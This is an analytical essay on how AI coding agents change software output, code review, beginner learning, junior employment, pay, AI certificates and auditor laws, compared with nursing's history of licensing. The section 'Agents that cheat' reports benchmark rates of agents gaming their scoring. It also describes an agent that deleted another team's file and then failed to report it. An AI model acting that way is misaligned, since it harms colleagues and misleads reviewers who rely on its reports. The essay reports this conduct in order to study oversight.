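Developers save their work in commits, small bundles of related changes. When the work is ready, they submit a pull request, which asks colleagues to review it and add it to the project. From time to time they package the project as a numbered release for users. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. The gains were smaller for pull requests and smaller still for releases, as the figures below show for developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool.

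| Measure | Level compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the people who review and release it. A simplified version with a single stage shows how tight the limit is. Let X be the AI's output and H the human effort, both starting at 1 and counting equally. The finished output is

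Y = (0.5 × X⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where the power of −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If the AI doubles X while H stays at 1, Y rises to about 1.21. If the AI produces unlimited code, Y rises only to

0.5^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26.

The gap between 180 percent and 30 percent is imprecise. Most developers had published no releases in the weeks before they adopted a tool, so Demirer and colleagues had to exclude them from the comparison of releases. The two figures therefore describe different groups of people. A release may also contain more than it used to, which a count of releases would miss. The data cover only public projects, not software that companies write for their own use.

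The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, most sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps has not risen on any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues tracked, and a growing share of new apps has almost no users. Users may need time to discover them. If people don't want these apps, though, the hard part for their makers was deciding what to build.

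### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at one software company, using records from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their monthly completed pull requests within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

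Developers can inflate this number by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and developers worked only about one more day a month. He and his coauthors compared each developer's output before and after she started using AI, adjusting for changes in her colleagues' output over the same months, and estimated that AI raised it to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for everyone at once, so they couldn't tell how much of it was due to AI. Developers who used AI most tripled their output and the lightest users gained nothing, but this may be because more productive people use the tools more.

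The number of people reviewing the code grew by only 50%. The figures below are the company's percentages, rescaled so that early 2025 equals 100 pull requests.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | about 65 |
| An AI reviewed it | 19 | about 260 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | about 99 |

People commented on more pull requests, roughly in line with the increase in reviewers, but they could not keep up with the rest. The company approved some changes without comment and let AI review others, and the number of pull requests that no person looked at rose about ninefold. Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20 percent longer to go from a person's first review to merge.

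Quality did not drop by the available measures. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the old reviewing had been a formality, since reviewers were already approving about half of all pull requests without comment. But these measures catch faults that someone notices quickly, and would miss an undiscovered security hole or code that will be hard to change in two years.

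Demirer and colleagues' results suggest that human review slows how quickly firms finish software. This company avoided that delay by reviewing less, so it matters a great deal how often unreviewed work is bad.

Results from the company's older software also suggest that supplying context takes expertise. Using AI raised developers' output by 44 percent in codebases started since 2022, but by only about 12 percent in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. An agent can read old code but not the reasons for it, which may be known only to people who have worked on it for years. But the newer code also used more modern languages and tools, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations.

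### Agents that cheat

A reviewer who approves a change without reading it relies on the agent's report and on the tests. Agents sometimes get a good result dishonestly, for example by tampering with whatever scores their work. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

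In one scenario, the testers asked an agent to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A reviewer who checked only whether there was more space would have seen a success. To catch the fault, the reviewer had to know what the agent should have left alone.

The average developer at He and colleagues' company submitted about 44 pull requests a month. If her agent cheated on 4.1 percent of them, she would get about two bad changes a month. At 0.8 percent, she would get one roughly every three months. These rates may not apply to everyday work, because Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private and may have chosen tasks that encourage shortcuts. The rates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent, but according to Faisal its true rate could be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

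A lower rate means less damage, but it may not make checking easier, because a reviewer who has approved a hundred honest changes has little reason to read the next one closely.

### What beginners learn when AI writes the code

If checking is the part of the job that most needs a programmer, beginners have to learn to check. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether using AI gets in the way of that learning. Developers completed two coding tasks using Trio, a set of ready-made tools for the programming language Python that was new to all of them. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the answer on request, while the others worked by hand.

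According to Anthropic, the AI company that published the trial, the 52 participants were mostly junior and had used Python at least weekly for more than a year. They had 35 minutes for the tasks and knew that a quiz without AI would follow. The quiz focused on finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts, the skills a person needs to check an agent's work.

Participants who had used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for those who had worked by hand. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The group without AI made more mistakes while working, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that fixing them was how that group learned.

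They also watched recordings of participants' screens and sorted 24 of those who had AI into six groups by how they used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
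| Handed over all the coding | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Asked it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

People who used AI to understand the code did about as well as those who had no AI. Those who asked the assistant to find and fix their errors scored worst and were also the slowest. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so more able or curious people may have asked better questions. The top group had only two people, so its 86 percent score means very little.

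The trial is good evidence that people can finish a task with AI and learn less from it, but much weaker evidence about never-skilling over a career. Participants spent about half an hour with one unfamiliar tool and took the quiz minutes later. A junior developer who uses agents for three years may catch up as she meets the same ideas again, or she may fall further behind. The assistant in the trial also answered only when asked. A coding agent that makes all the changes itself leaves a beginner even less to do, so it could reduce learning more.

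### Who will train the reviewers

Russinovich and Hanselman think that companies are about to stop producing people who can check code. In their account, companies used to hire beginners to fix simple bugs and write small features, often about ten for each technical lead. The work was useful and taught the beginners how the system fitted together, and some of them became leads.

Agents now do much of that simple work. Russinovich and Hanselman argue that agents make an experienced engineer several times faster but slow down a beginner who can't tell good output from bad. In one Microsoft project, seven engineers working part-time produced a preview version of a product in ten weeks, with AI generating 98 percent of the 110,000 lines of code. Such results give companies good reason to hire experienced people and automate the work of beginners, which saves money immediately but leads to a shortage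 of experienced people years later.

Their remedy is for companies to keep hiring beginners, accept that they will reduce a team's output at first, and assign each one to a preceptor, an experienced engineer trained to teach. Hospitals use the same word for a nurse who supervises a new graduate. Each preceptor would work with three to five beginners on a real product for at least a year. The beginners would help write instructions, find errors and review code, and the preceptor would read their exchanges with the AI to see what they had misunderstood. The coding tools would have a setting for beginners that asks them questions before it produces code.

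It is difficult to settle who should pay to train beginners. The old nursing schools covered the cost with students' work on the wards, and software companies once covered it with beginners' bug fixes. If an agent can fix the bugs for less, companies lose that way of paying for training. A company that trains an engineer may also lose them to a rival, as the System Development Corporation found in the 1950s and 1960s, so each company is better off if others do the training.

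In He and colleagues' study of one company, junior developers completed about 27 percent more pull requests after adopting AI, which doesn't fit the claim that AI holds beginners back. Senior developers completed 42 percent more and the next grade up 39 percent more, but the differences between grades were too small to be statistically reliable. The number of pull requests doesn't measure how good the work was or how much of a reviewer's time it took, so a beginner could complete more while slowing her colleagues down.

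### Jobs for young developers

Employers seem to be hiring fewer beginners, though economists disagree about why. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records up to June 2026 for millions of American workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. The August 2026 version found no sign that AI had caused widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

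The 19 percent measures how far two groups have moved apart. Silicon Canals reports that employment of young workers fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed jobs between November 2022 and June 2026 and grew by about 10 percent in the others. The first group is therefore at

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

of the level it would have reached by growing like the second. The figure covers all the exposed occupations together, but software development is one of those where young workers' employment has clearly fallen, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026).

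Wladawsky-Berger also quotes an explanation suggested by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, that AI replaces codified knowledge. Young workers rely mostly on what they learned from courses and books, which AI has also absorbed, while older workers know more things that nobody wrote down.

Hosseini and Lichtinger's *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025, revised May 2026) provides similar evidence from job histories. The revised version analyses the résumés of 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms, and counts a firm as having adopted AI once it advertised for people to build AI into its work. According to an abstract of the paper, junior employment at these firms then declined sharply. AI World reports that, in the 2025 version, their senior employment kept growing.

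### Interest rates and overhiring

Higher interest rates are one rival explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Software companies often borrow or raise money for products that will pay off years later, so higher rates affect them strongly. Lodefalk (2026), who studies AI and monetary policy together, begins with a popular chart in which American share prices rise by more than 70 percent after November 2022 while job openings fall by more than 30 percent. The chart suggests that AI is responsible, but interest rates rose at about the same time.

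The other possible explanation is overhiring. Technology companies took on many people during the pandemic, and some later decided they had too many. These companies often stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone, which hurts people leaving college most. The concentration of losses among the young therefore doesn't prove that AI caused them.

The early timing favours these explanations. Junior hiring at the firms Hosseini and Lichtinger studied slowed from the start of 2023, when most programmers had no AI tools stronger than autocomplete and a chatbot. Coding agents that could complete whole tasks became common only in 2025. ADP Research found that the United States already employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier.

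Later figures fit the AI explanation better. The central bank began cutting rates in September 2024, and companies have had several years to shed any extra staff they hired in the pandemic. Yet the gap for young workers has widened steadily since August 2025, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported it at 13 percent. That 13 percent estimate also compared workers within the same firm. Higher interest rates should affect a firm's whole staff, so they can't easily explain why young people lost ground mainly in the jobs most exposed to AI, unless firms chose to cut those jobs first.

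Interest rates and overhiring most likely caused much of the early fall in software hiring, and AI has probably caused a growing part of it since. Neither study ran an experiment, so the size of AI's share remains uncertain.

### What developers earn

*Brynjolfsson, Chandar & Chen — Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), a summary of the payroll study's 2025 version, reports that employers had adjusted headcount rather than wages. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, and leaving a post empty is easier. Average pay can also hide a fall in what beginners can earn, because those who still get hired may be the strongest candidates.

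Software developers' pay was high but growing slowly before AI agents became common. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median developer earned $133,080 in May 2024, about 42 percent more than the median registered nurse. Developers' pay had risen by less than 1 percent in a year, while prices rose by about 3 percent. The Bureau counts computer programmers separately, as people who mostly write code to someone else's design. Their median pay was $98,670, slightly less than the year before. As with nurses, we can't tell from these figures whether beginners did worse than senior workers.

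### Expert tasks or simple ones?

For experienced developers, agents have mostly taken over the simpler tasks, as Autor and Thompson expected. The remaining work is mainly writing specifications, supplying context and reviewing output, all of which draw on what an engineer already knew. Employment has fallen among young developers and held up among experienced ones, which fits their model, but there is no clear evidence yet of the rise in senior pay that the model predicts.

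When AI writes the code, beginners lose the hardest task they could do, which was writing code that worked. The remaining tasks need judgement that they would have acquired by writing code. If beginners continue to have too little work, there will eventually be fewer experienced engineers, and their scarcity alone may raise their pay.

For people outside the occupation, agents have removed the expert task in at least some kinds of software. A shop owner who wants a simple booking page can get one without a programmer and can see whether it works. At the company in He and colleagues' study, managers who had written little code increased their output by about 86 percent after adopting AI, the largest gain of any group. The growth in new apps also suggests that more people are making software. Few of these newcomers would appear in payroll records as developers, so the records can't show how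 much of the work anyone can now do.

The same shop owner would miss a race condition, so some software still needs a trained reviewer. But agents are improving quickly, and AI already reviews more changes than people do at the company where He and colleagues work. If automated review becomes reliable enough that companies stop asking engineers to read code, the hardest task left may be knowing what customers need, and many people who have never programmed could do that.

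## Certificates, auditors and legal duties for AI-related jobs

Anyone may direct a coding agent for pay without a credential. Since 2023, AI has led to a new job title that soon faded, a market for certificates, and some legal duties for employers. The strictest rules so far apply to outside auditors of AI companies, who are far fewer than the people using AI to write software.

### The prompt engineer

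A prompt engineer's job was to write good prompts, the instructions a person gives an AI model. The job title became famous soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Korn Ferry, a recruitment firm, puts salaries at up to $200,000 in *The Hottest Job of the Year Goes Cold*. Salesforce Ben, a technology website, reports offers as high as $375,000 from Anthropic and others for jobs that didn't require a technical degree. Searches for the role on the recruitment site Indeed peaked in April 2023, according to Fortune (2025).

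Employers never created many prompt engineering jobs. In *Prompt Engineer*, Vu and Oppenlaender (2025) collected LinkedIn advertisements for prompt engineers and four established jobs, including data scientist, from 60 countries on 7 April 2025. Only 72 of the 20,662 advertisements, about one in 290, were for prompt engineers. Vu and Oppenlaender argue that this was a favourable time to find jobs with that title, because people still wrote most prompts by hand and agents were not yet in general use. They counted only advertisements with "prompt engineer" in the title, so they missed jobs in which writing prompts was one task among several.

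Employers advertising for prompt engineers wanted an unusual mix of skills, mainly knowledge of AI, communication, prompt design and creative problem-solving. This mix differed clearly from what they wanted for the other four jobs. Vu and Oppenlaender conclude that prompt engineering is a distinct skill useful in many occupations, but "not a profession of its own".

Employers usually made prompt engineering part of other jobs, such as machine learning engineer, according to Indeed economist Allison Shrivastava, as reported by TechSpot. Microsoft asked 31,000 workers in 31 countries which new roles their companies were considering, and prompt engineer came second from last.

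Jared Spataro, a Microsoft marketing executive, said in Entrepreneur's *AI Just Took Over the Hottest Job…in AI* that users no longer need a perfect prompt because newer models understand more of the context and ask follow-up questions. Microsoft sells AI assistants, so he has a motive to describe them as easy to use, but the job advertisements support his explanation. It also fits Autor and Thompson's model of expertise, since the machines took over the job's most expert task. USC's *Taming the Genie* compares prompt engineers with the "internet researchers" of about thirty years ago, who knew how to get useful answers out of early search engines.

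Some employers still wanted specialists. In July 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute advertised for a senior prompt engineer at £65,000 to £135,000. The job involved finding out what advanced models could do and improving the software that lets them act as agents, so it required much more than writing good instructions.

Prompt engineers had no licence or reserved title, so anyone could claim to be one. If an association had written an exam for them in 2023, it would have tested people for a job that had almost disappeared by 2025.

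### Who sells certificates

The certificates now on sale are private, have no legal force, and test quite different things. In September 2025 OpenAI announced a plan to certify 10 million Americans in using AI by 2030. The International Association of Privacy Professionals sells a multiple-choice exam on AI law and risk management. ISACA, an association for computer-system auditors, offers a certificate in auditing AI to people who already hold certain audit credentials. Someone could pass an exam on AI law without being able to find a race condition in code written by an AI agent.

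All of these issuers have a commercial interest in persuading people that they need a certificate. Associations and training companies collect fees, and an AI company also gains customers who have learned to use its products. Some issuers advertise in articles that look like news. For example, the training company AI CERTs published an article advising companies on American AI policy that recommended the company's own "AI Policy Maker" certificate.

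There is little public evidence on how many people hold these certificates or whether employers pay holders more. OpenAI's figure of 10 million is a target for future certifications. If certified workers did earn more, that would be weak evidence that the certificates raise pay, because ambitious people are more likely to take the exam and might have earned more anyway.

The history of prompt engineering as a job is a reason for caution about AI certificates. Crouse (2025) recalls in *Forget Prompt Engineering* that courses promised quick routes to high-paying jobs. Companies instead began training employees in every kind of job to use AI. A credential in a skill that everyone is learning is unlikely to raise anyone's pay for long. The Certificate in Data Processing lost value in a related way, as it came to attract people who lacked other evidence of their ability.

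### What European law requires of staff

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on employers rather than individual workers. It distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems, from deployers, which use them in their work. Article 4 requires both to take steps to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks.

Legislators weakened this duty in July 2026. Article 4 originally told companies to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any particular person reaches a given level. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *AI literacy* that companies don't need certificates, standardised courses or an AI officer. It advises them to keep records of their training, because a company whose untrained staff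 cause harm may have breached its duty of care. These rules already apply to German companies whose developers use coding agents.

The act sets stricter duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, reject its output and stop it. The article also lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, as a risk.

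Article 26 requires the deployer to give this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters because a trained clerk who sees a system rejecting good applicants can't help them unless her employer lets her overrule it. But the act sets no exam for overseers, so each employer decides who is competent, much as New York's hospitals decided what their aides could do. The act is more specific about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, where two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

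The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them with a regulation that came into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products (Data Protection Report, 2026). The delay gives Europe's standards committee time to write the technical standards that companies will follow.

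Few people who direct coding agents will have these stricter duties, because the act regulates what an AI system is used for, not how software was written. An agent that writes a hospital's billing program is not normally a high-risk system. The duties would apply if the hospital bought or built an AI system to decide which patients doctors should see first.

### Illinois and the White House accord

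American lawmakers have focused less on companies' staff than on outside checks on the companies that build the most powerful models. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of these companies (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law covers "large frontier developers", which are companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year.

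The Illinois Senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out the auditor's work. The developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The auditor checks whether the developer followed the framework, assesses its internal controls and reports any significant departures. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days. Because the developer writes much of the standard that the auditor applies, it could pass the audit by following a weak framework.

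The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The law firm Latham & Watkins gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the law covers, a first penalty would be at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

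Six companies have promised to hire auditors much sooner. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in September 2026, and in December they agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
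| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members review whether it has kept its promises |

These promises are voluntary, and the companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards they might be expected to check.

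### Who can be an auditor

The Illinois bill requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. It doesn't specify how an auditor should demonstrate this and names no body to judge it. In practice the developer decides whether an auditor qualifies, and the attorney general could object later.

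The White House accord leaves even more undefined, including who may assess a company, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest (Avani Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). An assessor might help design a company's safety controls and then report favourably on them, or agree to a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and independent checks on the quality of assessments.

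Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments, and so would gain from rules that keep out less qualified competitors. So would Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, who made a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). The article's summary openly argues that a credible market would protect the public and also protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones.

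California has gone furthest towards a licence. In September 2026 its governor signed two laws, which Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) summarises. One sets criteria for organisations that verify AI systems. The other requires a state agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out audits needed to comply with state law. Registration is in effect a licence, but a narrow one, since an unregistered researcher may still test a model for a company that wants to know the result.

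The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because it thought California would create its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws. Virginia's legislature has so far only asked a commission to recommend how to license AI auditors, and may consider a bill in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

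| | Who may do the audit | Who chooses or approves the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An external auditor, not defined further | The AI company |
| Illinois, from 2028 | A third party with "demonstrated competence" and no financial ties | The AI company |
| California, from 2029 | A registered auditor | The company, from the state's register |

Illinois will require audits but has no register of auditors. California will have a register, but its law on frontier developers doesn't require audits. Illinois's first audits are due a year before California's deadline for its register, so Illinois can't rely on California to have vetted the auditors.

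### Is there an accreditation body?

No single body accredits people or firms to audit frontier AI models, though accreditation exists for some related work. *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that an accounting firm won approval to certify other organisations' management of AI. This kind of certificate shows that a company has procedures for managing AI, but doesn't establish that a particular model is safe. The American accountants' institute has also joined with the company AIUC to combine a standard report on a client's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

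In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, fund them through fees from AI companies and decide which auditor examines which company. They compare it with the system for public companies, whose auditors answer to an independent board under government oversight. Assigning auditors to companies would remove auditors' incentive to please a client, which neither a licence nor an exam can do. But joining the fee scheme would be voluntary, so a company that expected a bad report might stay out.

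The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, notes that auditors also have reputations to protect. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had committed fraud. The case also suggests that concern for reputation can fail to prevent bad audits, because Andersen had a great reputation to lose and approved the accounts anyway. Congress set up the independent board for company auditors in 2002, after the scandal.

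An accreditation body would also need to know what a competent audit looks like. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to design tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know about an AI system. Nursing boards had an easier task when they began to require licences, because nurses already had a common exam and decades of agreed practice. For now, a body accrediting AI auditors might check their independence and experience more than the quality of their methods.

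### Should people who deploy AI-written software need a licence?

California's register and Virginia's study both concern auditors. Neither would affect the people who put AI-written software into hospitals, power stations or aircraft.

The case for licensing those people is that software faults are hard to see and often hurt people who had no say in buying the software. Patients don't choose the supplier of their infusion pumps, for example, and can't dismiss it as a hospital can. The computer scientist David Parnas, a licensed engineer in Canada, argued for licensing software engineers in the early 2000s. More recently, the newsletter learningloom argued in *AI Is Stress-Testing Software Engineering as a Profession* that engineers remain responsible for their systems however much of the work they automate, and that "the model did it" is no excuse. It recommends that engineers learn by running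 systems that can fail and being on call when they do. It doesn't propose a licence, but one could help enforce engineers' responsibility for their systems, because a board could stop a careless engineer from working and courts would have a professional standard to apply.

Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University and author of *The Licensing Racket*, thinks licensing boards react badly to new technology because most of their members come from the occupation and know little about the effects of regulation. She told Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025) about a programmer in Tennessee who sold schools and hospitals a system that used AI to recognise the faces of people they wanted to keep out. The state board for alarm installers decided that this was close enough to installing alarms to need a licence. The programmer said that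 getting one would have taken months, and that competitors caught up and his business failed.

One man's account of an alarm board is weak evidence about aircraft software. But a board that licensed people to deploy critical software would have the same opportunity to stretch its authority, because it would have to decide what counts as critical. The software in an infusion pump clearly would, and a hospital's appointment-booking page might.

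Some of the objections to the software engineer's licence would apply here too. An exam would quickly fall behind coding agents, and if states kept the industrial exemption, the licence would not cover most of the people who write critical software. A licensed reviewer might also approve changes without reading them.

The case for a licence is therefore much stronger for a short list of dangerous systems than for software in general. Even for those systems, it depends on an exam that can identify people who find the faults an agent leaves behind. A test on programming or AI law would not be enough.

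### AI that does licensed work

Allensworth also points out that AI now does work that the law reserves for licence-holders. If an unlicensed person wrote a funeral services contract for a customer, the state bar, which regulates lawyers, might order her to stop. If ChatGPT writes the contract, it is much less clear whom the bar should pursue, because the customer only asked for help and OpenAI may not know that the contract exists.

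Allensworth attributes the resistance to AI legal advice to two concerns: customers may get bad advice, and lawyers may lose income to a cheap substitute. She expects the bar to resist but eventually to accept that much of what now counts as practising law no longer requires a lawyer. She welcomes this because many people can't afford one. She also expects that lawyers who can't use AI tools will soon be committing malpractice. AI could therefore reduce the work reserved for licensed lawyers while adding to what they must know.

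A licence to deploy AI-written software would have the same problem. A state could forbid an unlicensed consultant to sell the shop owner a payment system, but she could ask an agent to build one for her own shop. New York's nursing law of 1938 left a similar gap by covering only people who nursed for pay. The gap mattered less in nursing because a woman who nursed her own relatives could look after only one household, while a single AI system can write contracts or payment software for millions of people.

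## What the nursing comparison predicts, and where it breaks down

Nursing became a mass occupation with a licence, while programming grew large and well paid without one. Anyone who expects the work of directing coding agents to follow nursing relies on five premises:

1. AI lets people with less training do software work that used to need a programmer.
2. Demand for software grows enough to employ them.
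3. Harm from faulty software leads governments to create registers or licences.
4. Employers and schools, more than the workers themselves, decide on credentials and pay.
5. The work goes on needing people.

If all five are true, directing agents becomes a large salaried occupation with a credential, and the people who do it have limited control over who gets in or what the job pays. The premises don't all matter equally. Without a licence the occupation could still be large, as programming was, but without demand or a need for people there would be nobody to license. Five premises are also a lot to get right. If each had a 70 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all of them were true would be

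0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17.

The premises aren't really independent, since a large untrained workforce would probably cause more harm and so make a licence more likely. But each premise is easier to believe than the whole argument.

### Nurse practitioners and doctors' work

Nurse practitioners are a good example of people with less training taking over expert work. They are registered nurses, usually with a master's degree, who diagnose patients, interpret tests and prescribe medicines, which only doctors once did. The economist David Autor uses this example in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (Autor, 2024) to argue that AI could let more people do work now reserved for doctors, lawyers and software engineers.

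In the early 1960s a group of nurses and doctors saw that family doctors were scarce and that registered nurses knew more than their jobs let them use. They set up training programmes and a certificate for nurse practitioners, then had to persuade states to widen the nurses' scope of practice despite opposition from the American Medical Association. Electronic records later gave nurse practitioners their patients' full histories and made it easier to consult colleagues, and a 2012 study that Autor cites found that this made their decisions quicker and better. The number of nurse practitioners rose from about 81,000 in 2011 to 224,000 in 2022, when their median pay was $125,900.

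Autor expects AI to support other workers' judgement in a similar way. He cites three studies from 2023. Programmers with an autocomplete tool finished a task about 56 percent faster. Professionals with ChatGPT wrote in 40 percent less time, and the weakest writers did about as well as the average writer without it. Customer service agents with an AI adviser took three months to reach a level that normally took ten.

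The example is weaker evidence about untrained people than it seems, because a nurse practitioner has a nursing degree, a licence and a master's. Autor makes this point himself when he imagines replacing the fuse box in his old house with the help of a YouTube video, finding that his box doesn't match the one on screen, and risking a shock or a fire. The video is useful to someone who already knows how to handle high voltages. By this reasoning, AI would help a network technician take on a programmer's work before it helped a shop owner do so.

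Training also affects whether people use AI well. In another trial that Autor cites, an AI system's readings of scans were at least as accurate as those of nearly two thirds of the radiologists, yet giving the radiologists its predictions did not improve their diagnoses. They often overruled its confident predictions and deferred to its uncertain ones.

A coding agent also does more than an electronic record. The record informs a nurse practitioner, who decides on the treatment, whereas the agent makes most of the decisions itself and a person approves the result. This is closer to what happened to taxi drivers. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) describes an AI program in Yokohama that suggested routes to taxi drivers and removed most of experienced drivers' advantage over novices. London has as many traditional cab drivers as ever, but their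 earnings fell by about 10 percent when Uber arrived.

### What supervision rules did to pay and prices

States set different limits on what nurse practitioners could do alone, so economists could measure what happens when the law moves the boundary between two occupations. One nurse practitioner with offices in Illinois and Missouri could prescribe codeine cough syrup in Illinois, but in Missouri had to interrupt a doctor to get the prescription written.

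In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2014), the researchers sorted states by their rules on controlled drugs such as codeine. Some let nurse practitioners prescribe these drugs independently, some required a doctor's supervision, and some did not let them prescribe such drugs at all. Eleven states relaxed their rules between 2000 and 2011. The study estimated

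log of hourly pay = b₁ × (supervision required) + b₂ × (not allowed) + state effect + year effect + personal characteristics + error,

where b₁ and b₂ measure each rule against independent prescribing. It did this separately for nurse practitioners and doctors, and used a similar method for hours worked.

| Effect of requiring supervision | Nurse practitioners | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | about 14% lower | about 7% higher |
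| Hours worked in a year | 6 to 14% lower | 6 to 9% higher |

To study prices, Kleiner and his co-authors used almost 30 million insurance claims for routine check-ups of healthy children, which both doctors and nurse practitioners carry out. A check-up typically cost about $100. It cost about $6 more where the state required nurse practitioners to be supervised and about $16 more where they could not prescribe controlled drugs. They found no sign that the rules affected infant deaths or doctors' malpractice premiums.

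These results suggest that people with less training can take over some expert work, customers then pay less, and part of the experts' pay moves to the newcomers. The pay estimates have weaknesses. The government survey did not identify nurse practitioners, so the study used registered nurses with graduate degrees, a group that includes managers and teachers. The outright ban also had a smaller and less certain effect on pay than the supervision rule, which is unexpected if doctors' control held pay down. Infant deaths are a crude measure of quality because few babies die from a poor check-up.

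For software, the study is most useful as a guide to rules about who must approve the work. If a state or a large customer required a senior engineer to approve everything an agent wrote, senior engineers would probably earn more, newcomers would earn less and software would cost more. The rule could still be worthwhile if the engineers caught serious faults, but their higher pay would not show that they did.

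Nurse practitioners needed legal permission to diagnose and prescribe, and once they had it, the law still kept most other people out. Nobody needs such permission to write software, so newcomers can start at once, but they have no legally protected work to support their pay.

### Will people want enough software?

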